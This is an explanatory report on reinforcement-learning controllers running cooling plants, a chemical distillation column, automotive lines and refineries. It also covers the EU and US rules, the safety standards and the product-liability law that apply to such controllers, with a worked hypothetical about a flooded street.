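- The software discarded actions whose effects it could not predict with confidence.
- It checked the remaining actions against the operators' limits, and the local control system checked them again.
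- Google monitored the system continuously for broken limits.
- The cloud software and the site stayed in constant communication.
- If the controller broke a limit, the plant switched automatically to a neutral state.
- Each handover was gradual, to avoid sudden changes.
- The site's ordinary rules remained available as a fallback.
- Operators could override the controller at any time.

Google also gave up some savings by keeping the controller within a narrower range of settings than it could have used. The reported improvement in cooling efficiency still rose from 12 per cent at launch to about 30 per cent nine months later. Gamble and Gao attribute the rise to the growing supply of training data. However, they compared the system with the sites' past performance, so changes in weather, equipment or the software itself could also have contributed.

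### Testing the method in two commercial buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports a later trial with a much better comparison. The researchers tested a similar controller at a university and at a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Both sites had a chiller plant, which produces cold water for air conditioning. The researchers' partner, Trane Technologies, supplied the existing rule-based controls.

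Ten neural networks, trained on the same data from different random starting points, predicted the energy use and the future value of each measurement that had a limit. If the networks disagreed widely, the controller treated the prediction as uncertain. Every five minutes it considered up to 100,000 combinations of settings. For measurements with an upper limit, it kept only those for which

average prediction + standard deviation ≤ limit

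and from these it normally chose the one with the lowest

average predicted energy + standard deviation.

In an invented example, the chilled water must stay at or below 7 °C.

| Settings | Predicted power (kW) | Predicted water temperature (°C) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 ± 10 | 6.5 ± 0.2 | Allowed, with a score of 510 |
| B | 470 ± 60 | 6.6 ± 0.3 | Allowed, with a score of 530 |
| C | 450 ± 10 | 6.9 ± 0.2 | Rejected, because 6.9 + 0.2 exceeds 7 |

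The controller would choose A, although B might use less power. In 5 per cent of decisions it experimented by subtracting the standard deviation from the energy prediction instead of adding it. B's score would then be 410 and A's 490, so it would favour B and learn more about those settings. The networks retrained daily on the new data.

The researchers alternated daily between the learned controller and Trane's rules. They discarded the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. Over three months at each site, the learned controller used 9 per cent less energy at the university and 13 per cent less at the other building. It stayed within the limits about as often as the rules did.

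The staff had tuned Trane's rules before the trial, so the savings compared with a typical plant might be larger. But the tests took place mainly while the weather was changing between warm and cool. The controller saved less when it was hot and the machines were near full capacity, so average savings over the hottest months could be lower.

Luo and colleagues list not needing a detailed physical model as an advantage over MPC, but the project still took a great deal of engineering. The old rules had often used the same settings, so the early networks' predictions of energy use depended on the weather and load and hardly at all on the controller's actions. Agreement among ten networks would not reveal this fault, because all ten could have it. The team wrote tests based on known facts, such as that running too many chillers at low load wastes energy. They then reduced the 176 available measurements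 to 50, and eventually trained only on data from days when the learned controller was running, even though the old rules had produced about ten times as much.

Handwritten rules replaced part of the learned controller. A chiller could not switch on and off more than once every two hours, but the controller's neural networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead, so a fixed rule set the number of chillers running.

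The building managers had never had to write down everything they considered unacceptable. The final list had 59 limits on the controller's actions and 24 on the resulting measurements. Sometimes no combination of settings satisfied them all. When that happened, or when the controller broke a limit by too much, control returned to Trane's rules. Either company could also switch the controller off, and a Trane operator then had to switch it back on by hand.

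The controller learned to correct for faulty sensors. One chiller's thermometer read 2 °F higher than the main one, so the controller chose a chiller set point of 47 °F to get water at 45 °F. This saved energy, but if a technician recalibrated the thermometer, the correction would be wrong until the networks had new data.

### Cooling after the trials

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts the work in commercial buildings as two live experiments, not a lasting rollout. It does not count Google's data centres as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning, because their controller may have used predictive control. Luo and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google or DeepMind, describe their reinforcement-learning algorithm as similar to the one in the data centres, so the disagreement is probably about what to call the data-centre controller.

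Gao and others from the Google project founded Phaidra, a company that says its system controls cooling fully autonomously at the drug company Merck's largest manufacturing site. Gao says the Pennsylvania site makes vaccines and has 62,000 tons of cooling capacity, enough to remove about 217 megawatts of heat. Merck had used the system for more than two years by the time of his interview. The first trial, at one of its chiller plants, reduced energy use by 16 per cent.

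The data-centre company Equinix has also installed learned controls at several sites. Equinix's *The Sustainability Stack* (2026) reports saving 900 megawatt-hours a year at one Frankfurt data centre, or about 100 kilowatts on average. In May 2026 the company was still considering a wider rollout. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites savings of 14 to 21 per cent at another working data centre, where engineers had trained the controller on existing records.

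These figures are of limited use to the next owner. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another site can achieve. A poorly tuned plant has more room for savings than a well-tuned one, and few trials switched back and forth between controllers as those in the commercial buildings did.

### A distillation column at ENEOS Materials

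The Yokkaichi plant in Japan separates butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. Operators adjusted two valves on one column about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and the product pure while using as much waste heat as possible in place of steam. Rain or a sudden change in air temperature could upset the column. Staff had tried and failed to automate the valves with the plant's basic control system and with advanced control.

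In August 2020 the plant's owner, JSR, and the control supplier Yokogawa began a project to have a learned controller operate the valves, with a subsidy from Japan's economy ministry. JSR later sold the business, which became ENEOS Materials. In Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article that Yokogawa sponsored, ENEOS Materials manager Yoshiro Sakura says the company did not want to replace controls that already worked, so it chose a column that still needed frequent attention from operators.

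Yokogawa had developed the algorithm, factorial kernel dynamic policy programming, with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology in 2018. Dynamic policy programming improves the policy in small steps by penalising large departures from the previous version. The kernel method estimates how good an action will be in a new situation from its results in similar ones. "Factorial" means that the algorithm handles the valves separately. Five valves with ten settings each have 100,000 combinations but only 50 individual settings, so handling them separately takes much less computing. According to Yokogawa (2022), the algorithm needs relatively few learning trials.

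The policy learned on a simulator. Engineers then checked its decisions against past records, including periods when problems occurred, and against live data. It ran in advisory mode for six months, with operators entering the settings they accepted. The engineers let it control the plant directly only after this. Fixed rules limited the valve settings, the plant's alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could return to ordinary control.

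From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the policy ran the column for 840 hours without a manual takeover or any off-specification product. But in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, one of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls from operators who asked whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not considered. Nobody stopped it, but this was a trial that both companies wanted to complete.

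After a maintenance shutdown, the controller ran for most of another year, while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C. ENEOS Materials formally adopted it in March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) reported that the same model remained usable after changes to the plant during a shutdown. According to Yokogawa's later account, however, a new, more stable version began running after the shutdown, in April 2022. If so, the year in service is weaker evidence that a policy can keep working after changes to a plant without retraining, though the old version may have been usable too.

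By 2026 the controller had been in use for more than four years, and Sakura reported no problems related to the model. Many MPCs lose much of their value sooner than that. The staff said the controller kept the level within 5 per cent of its target, and they were working on a version that could hold it within 2 per cent. They also hoped to use the method in the plant that turns butadiene into rubber, but expected that to be difficult.

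### What would test the 40 per cent saving

Yokogawa and ENEOS Materials say the controller reduced steam use and the related carbon dioxide emissions by 40 per cent compared with manual control. According to a footnote in the 2023 announcement, the baseline is the steam previously used to maintain the column's liquid level, so the figure does not apply to the whole plant's steam use.

The companies have not published the data behind the figure, and a change in production could have affected it. Suppose the column used 100 tonnes of steam a day under manual control and 60 under the learned controller. If it also made 20 per cent less butadiene under the learned controller, the saving per tonne of product would be 25 per cent rather than 40.

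An independent test could alternate manual and learned control week by week, in random order, as Luo and colleagues did day by day. An outside organisation would record steam, feed rate, feed composition, outdoor temperature and product purity, and would decide how to calculate the saving before seeing the results. Operators would need to practise manual control first, because after four years of watching the controller they might run the column less well by hand than they did in 2021, which would make the controller look better.

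Manual control is also an easy standard to beat, because a person who adjusts two valves every 15 minutes cannot respond to changes in between. A stricter test would also compare the learned controller with a newly designed MPC or a set of simple rules. Without that comparison, some or all of the saving could come from using any kind of automation rather than from reinforcement learning. The staff say earlier attempts at automation failed, but the companies have not described how much work went into them.

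### Two hundred model pairs on automotive lines

ENEOS Materials has one learned controller on one column. Liveline Technologies, a Michigan company, manages more than 200 pairs of models on ten production lines that make polymer car parts. *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (2026), by Gu, Cook and colleagues, all Liveline employees, describes the system, which has been in production since 2023.

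Each product on each line has its own model to predict how the process will respond and its own policy, trained by reinforcement learning with that model as the simulator. Both go out of date as raw materials vary and tools wear, so software reviews every pair weekly. If a pair needs retraining, the software trains several versions of the prediction model and keeps the best, then does the same for the policy. Products average 3.2 retraining cycles a quarter, about two-thirds of them because of changes to equipment or the process.

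Only 78 per cent of retrained models pass their tests on past production data. A basic controller always runs in parallel and takes over if the learned controller is unavailable or outputs settings outside the permitted range, or if an operator overrides it. Gu and colleagues report no safety incidents attributed to the learned controllers.

The performance measure, C_pk, compares the variation in a product with its permitted limits. It is the distance from the average to the nearer limit, divided by three standard deviations. It averaged 3.05 with well-tuned basic control and between 3.37 and 3.81 with the learned policies, an improvement of 10 to 25 per cent. The comparison uses the same production runs for each method, but a real run can have only one controller, so at least some of these results must come from simulation. A policy can look better than it is if it exploits errors in the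 model it trained on.

The most unusual part of the system is an allowance for operators' trust. The software ranks candidate policies by

score = 0.3 × reward + 0.2 × C_pk − 0.5 × departure from operators' usual settings.

If all three quantities are on a scale from 0 to 1, a policy with a reward and C_pk of 0.9 that departs from usual practice by 0.4 scores 0.25. A weaker policy, with 0.7 for both and a departure of 0.1, scores higher, at 0.30.

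At one factory, Liveline removed the last term for six months. Operators then overrode 23 per cent of the policies, although these had met all the technical requirements. The study covered only 15 policies, of which three would be 20 per cent and four would be 27, so the figure must measure something slightly different or contain an error. With so few policies, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 55 per cent. Gu and colleagues give no override rate for the same factory with the term in place, so the size of its effect is unknown.

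The result fits what happened at refineries, where operators switched off MPCs they could not follow. But the trust term penalises good ideas along with bad ones. Google's operators initially thought the best recommendations were mistakes, and the operators at Yokkaichi wanted to stop a controller they later relied on. Liveline's formula would heavily penalise policies like these. Six months in advisory mode took longer, but it let the Yokkaichi operators judge unfamiliar moves by their results.

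### Refineries, grids and water

Refineries have used learned controllers in closed loop. *Closed-loop control on a refinery debutanizer, FCC riser and diesel stripper* describes three applications at an unnamed US refinery. Buenemann, who wrote it, is a marketing manager at Imubit, which supplied the software. The software learns a model of each unit from the unit's operating history. Every minute, it sends new targets to the existing advanced or basic control, within limits that the plant's engineers set.

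On the diesel unit, the refinery used to measure the flash point in the laboratory three or four times a day. The results were imprecise, so operators kept the flash point several degrees above the legal or commercial minimum and made less diesel than they could have. The learned model estimates the flash point continuously, which let operators reduce that margin. The controller at Garyville was already estimating kerosene's flash point for the same reason in 1996.

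Operators used to change the catalytic cracker's reactor temperature about once a week, while the learned controller makes small changes all the time. The yield improved, but the gains slowed when changes elsewhere in the refinery altered the feed, and the engineers had to retrain the model. Buenemann gives no figures for savings or uptime at any of the units. She says that the refinery trained its operators before start-up, and that their trust determines how much value such a controller delivers.

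There is much less evidence of learned controllers running power grids. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports that the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to manage grid operations, speed up studies of new connections and support operators in real time. The funding does not show that any of these tools runs in closed loop, and tools that support operators usually only give advice. France's zone controllers act without waiting for a person, but they use MPC rather than a learned controller. Grid companies may also have less to gain from using learned control to balance supply and demand, the task they automated first, because a simple formula already does it well.

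Water utilities are in a similar position. Louisville's sewer gates run in closed loop, but their optimiser uses a hydraulic model that engineers wrote. Rapp and colleagues found no drinking-water utility with a fully integrated AI application in continuous use, and more recent accounts do not show that this has changed.

### Few reported failures

None of the accounts of learned controllers in working plants describes an owner removing one permanently, but some describe another controller temporarily taking over. Liveline's basic controller did so during an early installation because the learned policy's settings went beyond what operators were comfortable with. Luo and colleagues had to investigate several occasions when control returned to Trane's rules. However, suppliers wrote or sponsored most of these accounts, and they have little reason to publicise a customer who abandoned the technology.

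Many projects probably end before a controller is switched on. Gao says that very few reinforcement-learning systems are in production outside the largest technology companies, and he blames poor data more than a lack of suitable tasks. Some of Phaidra's potential customers did not record their sensor readings, while others deleted them after 90 days. A plant that keeps only 90 days of readings cannot train a controller on data from the opposite season.

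## Rules and liability for learned controllers

In December 2026, operators in the European Union and the United States generally do not need an AI-specific permit before a learned controller starts running a pump or a valve. Nuclear protection systems are an exception, because the regulator must approve the software. The EU has passed a law with detailed duties for AI in infrastructure, but they do not start until December 2027. American federal agencies have so far mostly issued advice. The first big change comes on 9 December 2026, when EU law starts treating software as a product whose maker can be liable for accidents caused by defects.

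### What the EU's AI Act covers

Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component in the running of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The list clearly includes drinking water and power grids, but it omits refineries. It is less clear whether sewers are covered, because they carry water away rather than supply it. Railway equipment comes under separate EU product rules.

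What counts as a safety component is less clear. The Act as adopted in 2024 defines it as a part that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. The Act's introductory text is narrower, describing systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but that the infrastructure can run without, such as a water pressure monitor. A learned controller that schedules pumps to save electricity has no safety function, but it could flood homes by overfilling a tank. It probably meets the definition but probably doesn't fit the introductory text.

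The EU amended the Act in July 2026. The law firm summary *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*, from Cooley, mentions scope clarifications as well as later deadlines, so a supplier needs to check its product against the amended text. The National Law Review lists critical infrastructure among the uses whose high-risk duties moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* says the Act's general start date is still 2 August 2026. It also treats machinery as a special case, which may matter to a company that sells pumps with built-in AI.

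The delay applies to both developers and users, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. Their main duties are different.

| | Main duties for a high-risk system |
|---|---|
| Supplier | Manage risks throughout the system's life, check the training data, write technical documentation, build in automatic logs, make human oversight possible, and test accuracy, robustness and cyber security |
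| Operator | Follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents |

For infrastructure, the supplier normally checks its own compliance, without an outside review of the software beforehand. This is far lighter than the 39-month review at the Limerick nuclear plant. A company that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

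A controller already on the market before the deadline is largely exempt until someone significantly changes its design. This exemption is harder to apply to controllers that are retrained. Liveline reviews its car-part controllers weekly and retrains some of them, and a supplier to a water utility might do the same. The Act lets a supplier describe in its first assessment how a system will change as it learns, and changes within that description do not require a new assessment. Suppliers therefore have a good reason to settle the retraining procedure and its tests before the first sale.

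### American guidance and American rules

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, including those of Australia, Germany and Britain, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* on 3 December 2025. It covers AI in the computers and networks that run physical equipment. It is guidance, so operators are not legally required to follow it.

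CISA advises owners to ask first whether an established technology would do the job, a comparison that ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa have not published for their distillation column. It then advises owners to test the AI away from the live plant, keep a list of every AI component and everything that depends on it, and set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation. It also recommends training staff to check the AI against other evidence, such as a second sensor or the sound and vibration of a machine. It says contracts should require vendors to disclose any AI in a product and should let the operator disable it.

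CISA's most restrictive advice is to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop. Read strictly, this would return most learned controllers to advisory mode. Imubit's refinery software, for example, sends new targets every minute, too often for anyone to consider each one properly. But CISA also suggests using safety thresholds or a second sensor to trigger human intervention. A controller could then run in closed loop within fixed limits and call an operator when two level sensors disagree. CISA is firmer about large language models, the technology behind chatbots, writing that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

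NERC, the North American grid reliability body, develops and enforces mandatory standards, according to its chief executive (Robb, 2026). It does not license control-room software, and its standards hold grid companies responsible for results whatever software they use. Companies must staff real-time control positions with certified operators, who must act to keep the grid reliable. Operators still have that duty when a learned system recommends a switching action.

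NERC's cyber-security standards require companies to authorise and document software changes on their more important control systems. A company that retrains a controller on such a system would probably have to authorise and document each new version, which would make weekly retraining expensive.

NERC's recent work on new standards has concentrated on AI's demand for electricity. Texas RE's *Large Loads Reliability Guideline* describes non-binding recommendations, to be followed by mandatory standards, for handling large electricity users whose demand can change rapidly. NERC could do the same for AI in control rooms, issuing recommendations first and making some of them mandatory later.

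Some states have gone further than the federal government. A 2025 Montana law requires anyone who uses AI to control critical infrastructure to write a risk management policy, though only after deployment. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to list all their uses of AI within 60 days. Utilities must also disclose their AI policies, which the commission will compare with accepted governance frameworks, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that reports will be due twice a year and must state what kind of model each system uses.

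The order is binding, but it requires utilities only to disclose their systems, not to get permission for them. The commission fears made-up outputs, bias, configuration errors, cyber attacks and "functional brittleness". Utilities and regulators have described uses such as inspections, outage predictions, customer service and checking drone images for overgrown trees, none of which puts a learned controller in charge of equipment. The order's definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions or decisions for objectives set by people, which includes learned controllers and arguably ordinary model predictive control. The inventories could give the first reliable count of learned controllers at one state's utilities, if the companies state which systems act by themselves.

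### Reconstructing what a controller did

An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) said that most utilities would be unable to work out afterwards which data an AI system had used, what it had done or why. If so, most would struggle to follow CISA's advice on logging or to investigate an accident. But this is one person's judgment, and nobody appears to have tested it by asking a sample of utilities to reconstruct a decision.

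*Companies are failing to keep up with AI's sprawl* (Geller, 2026) offers some indirect support, reporting that three-quarters of organisations do not fully oversee the accounts that AI agents and other AI tools use. The figure covers organisations in general, and an AI office assistant with too much access is a different problem from a pump controller with poor records. Industrial plants may keep better records, because many already store their sensor readings and set points, though Phaidra found that some of its potential customers did not.

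Even a plant with good records may be unable to reconstruct a learned controller's decision. Suppose a controller read a tank level of 3.2 metres at 02:00 and started a pump. The stored reading and the pump's start time show what happened, but to find out why, an investigator also needs the exact version of the model, any corrections the software made to the reading, the limits in force and the alternatives the controller rejected. If the supplier has since retrained the model without keeping a copy of the old version, nobody can rerun the decision. CISA recommends logging the AI's inputs and outputs, and recording its actions under a separate identity so that investigators can distinguish them from an operator's.

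An investigator can use these records to repeat the calculation but may still not understand it. CISA calls it an open question whether current methods of explaining AI decisions are good enough for industrial use.

### Why safety standards keep learned controllers out of the safety system

The international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 builds on it for the process industry. Both are voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract requires them. IEC 61508 ranks safety functions by integrity level. In a system that acts only occasionally, a level 2 function fails on between one in 100 and one in 1,000 demands, and a level 3 function fails on between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000.

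The standard's 2010 edition rates software techniques by level and lists using artificial intelligence to correct faults as "not recommended" at levels 2 to 4. Designers may still use such a technique if they justify it. The entry also covers only one use of AI and predates modern machine learning. The larger obstacle is that the standard, like the US nuclear regulator, relies on checking the program against a written specification. In a trained network, a reviewer can't trace a requirement such as "stop the pump at 4.5 metres" to a line of code.

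Testing alone would take a long time. If a system fails on a fraction p of demands, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that p is below 0.01, the minimum for level 2, engineers need

(1 − 0.01)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which requires about 300 tests without a failure. Level 3 requires about 3,000. The tests must also resemble real emergencies, which are rare and varied, and retraining the model means starting again.

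ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, covers AI in functional safety. It is a technical report, so it sets no requirements. It sorts AI by its role and by how well existing methods can establish its safety. There are three safety categories. In the first, existing safety standards are enough. In the second, they are not, but engineers can identify the properties the system needs and additional ways to achieve them. In the third, no adequate method is known.

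| Role of the AI | Example at a pumping station |
|---|---|
| Makes automatic decisions within a safety function | A network decides whether to trip the pumps |
| Is part of a safety system but makes no automatic decisions | A network warns that the trip switch may be faulty |
| Helps engineers develop a safety system | Software suggests test cases for the trip |
| Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A learned controller chooses pump speeds and sometimes causes a trip |
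| Is outside it and separated well enough to have no effect | Software drafts the monthly report |

An owner can avoid most of the difficulty by choosing the fourth role, with a conventional safety system above the learned controller. The owner then has to show only that the safety system works and that the controller does not trigger it too often. Suppose the safety system fails on one demand in 100. If the old controls let the tank reach the trip level once in ten years, it overflows about once in 1,000 years. With the same safety system, a learned controller that lets the tank reach that level once a year raises the overflow rate to about once in 100 years.

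Google's data centres and the Yokkaichi column have fixed limits or interlocks around their learned controllers. CISA warns that AI systems may not meet the safety standards for infrastructure, and notes that most technical standards for AI were designed for office computing.

### Software as a product in EU liability law

Since 1985, people in the EU who are injured by a defective product have been able to claim from its manufacturer without proving carelessness. They have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. Lawyers disagreed about whether this covered software supplied separately from a machine. The new Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software, including AI systems, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it applies to products that reach the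 market or enter service after that date.

A software maker can no longer defend itself by showing that a defect appeared after the sale if the cause was an update, or a missing safety update, within its control. When deciding whether a product is defective, courts must also consider the effect of its ability to keep learning. If retraining substantially changes an older controller, the directive's introductory text suggests treating it as a new product from that moment.

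Claimants also get help with proof. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose the evidence it holds. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court may also presume a defect, or its link to the damage, if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. A breach of mandatory safety rules can also create a presumption of defect, so a supplier that neglects its AI Act duties after December 2027 may find it harder to defend a lawsuit.

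Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain losses. It covers injury and damage to homes and belongings, but excludes property used solely for business. In 2025, the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on fault-based claims involving AI, so those claims still depend on national law.

### A flooded street

Suppose a town's pumping station fills a drinking-water tank at night, when electricity is cheap. In 2027 a software vendor sells the utility a learned controller, and an engineering company, the integrator, installs it. The tank's level sensor reads one metre too high. The controller learns from the tank's past behaviour to subtract a metre, much as the controller in Luo and colleagues' trial learned to correct for a faulty thermometer.

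A technician then recalibrates the sensor and tells nobody. That night the controller aims for a level of 4 metres. The tank starts to overflow at 4.5 metres, but the controller still subtracts a metre from the now correct reading, gets 3.5 and keeps pumping. The software's upper-limit check uses the same wrong figure, so it doesn't stop the pumps either. A separate high-level switch sounds an alarm in the control room, but it is not wired to stop the pumps, and the operator misses the alarm. Water enters the tank 250 cubic metres an hour faster than it leaves, so 1,500 cubic metres overflow into the street in six hours. The flood does €800,000 of damage to homes and €100,000 to a bakery's ovens.

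| | Case against it | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | Its technician changed the sensor without checking the controller, and its operator missed the alarm | Nobody had warned it that the controller had learned a correction |
| Integrator | It wired the high-level switch to an alarm and not to a pump cut-off | The utility approved the design |
| Vendor | Its software ignored the raw reading when checking the limit | The utility should have reported the recalibration |

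The householders' simplest claim in the EU is probably against the vendor. They would argue that people are entitled to expect pump software to cope with sensor recalibration, which is routine maintenance. They would not have to show that a programmer was careless. The vendor could blame the sensor. But Louisville's sewer software rejects both readings when two sensors disagree, so a court could reasonably expect some protection against bad measurements.

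The integrator is also liable as a manufacturer if it sold the complete control system under its own name or substantially modified the software outside the vendor's control. If it only installed the system, the householders would normally have to prove it was at fault. They would usually have to prove fault against the utility too, unless national law imposes a stricter duty on water suppliers. A utility that trained its own controller could be liable as a manufacturer, because the directive counts a company that develops a product for its own use as one.

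The bakery cannot use the directive to recover the cost of its ovens, so it would need to show negligence or find another basis in national law. A court might then look closely at written procedures, as at Wivenhoe Dam. If the utility's manual required staff to check the controller after any sensor work, the technician's failure to do so would be hard to defend.

Householders can recover the full €800,000 from any company that is liable, and the companies then divide the cost among themselves. If the integrator pays and a court holds the vendor responsible for half, the integrator would expect €400,000 back. But if their contract caps the vendor's liability at €50,000, the integrator may recover only that amount. The cap does not limit the householders' claims. Utilities and integrators therefore have to read the vendor's licence as carefully as the controller's performance figures.

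The companies could use logs to decide how to divide the cost. A raw reading of 4.5 metres logged beside a corrected one of 3.5 would show the vendor's mistake, and the maintenance log would show the technician's. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs looks short here, because the directive gives victims three years to sue after they learn of the damage, the defect and who is responsible.

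In the United States, the claims would depend on the state. Courts have differed on whether software is a product, so householders might have to prove that the vendor was negligent. A city-owned utility might be immune for its decision to buy the controller, but it would have a weaker argument for immunity if staff failed to answer an alarm as its own rules required. CISA's advice is not binding, but a lawyer could present it as evidence of what a careful operator does, and it comes very close to recommending a pump cut-off that does not depend on the AI.

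### Will the rules slow useful adoption?

Some compliance costs are the same for a small controller as for a large one. If documentation and testing cost €100,000, a controller that saves €1 million a year repays them in about five weeks, while one that saves €20,000 a year takes five years. The rules would therefore be hardest on small water utilities, which already struggle to find staff for advanced control. The European Commission presented the postponement partly as a way to reduce compliance costs and encourage innovation, according to CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules*. Nuclear owners' reluctance to replace analogue protection systems shows how much an expensive approval process can discourage applicants, though the AI Act does not require such a process for infrastructure.

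The same postponement also supports the opposite view, that companies can cope with demanding rules if they know what evidence will satisfy them. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reports that the delay was partly meant to give companies technical standards and guidelines before the duties begin, so that they could turn legal requirements into working procedures. Liability law may also help, because a utility takes less risk in buying a controller if the vendor shares the cost of the controller's defects. Vendors will probably recover some of that cost through higher prices.

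Utilities were cautious even without AI rules. *Why can't utilities innovate?* (Roberts 2026), an interview with managers from Microsoft and the Californian utility PG&E, describes the problem as every utility wanting to be third to try a new grid technology. PG&E's Quinn Nakayama proposes paying someone to go first, as the Department of Energy did at Limerick. Learned controllers have been legal in most infrastructure for the past decade, but few utilities have let one run equipment. This suggests that removing rules alone would not produce much adoption, though it does not show that adding them would help.

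Nobody can measure the AI Act's effect on infrastructure, because its main duties do not yet apply. The unclear definition of a safety component is a more immediate problem. A utility that cannot tell whether a pump scheduler is high-risk can pay for compliance it may not need, risk a fine, or keep the float switch and fixed schedule it already has.
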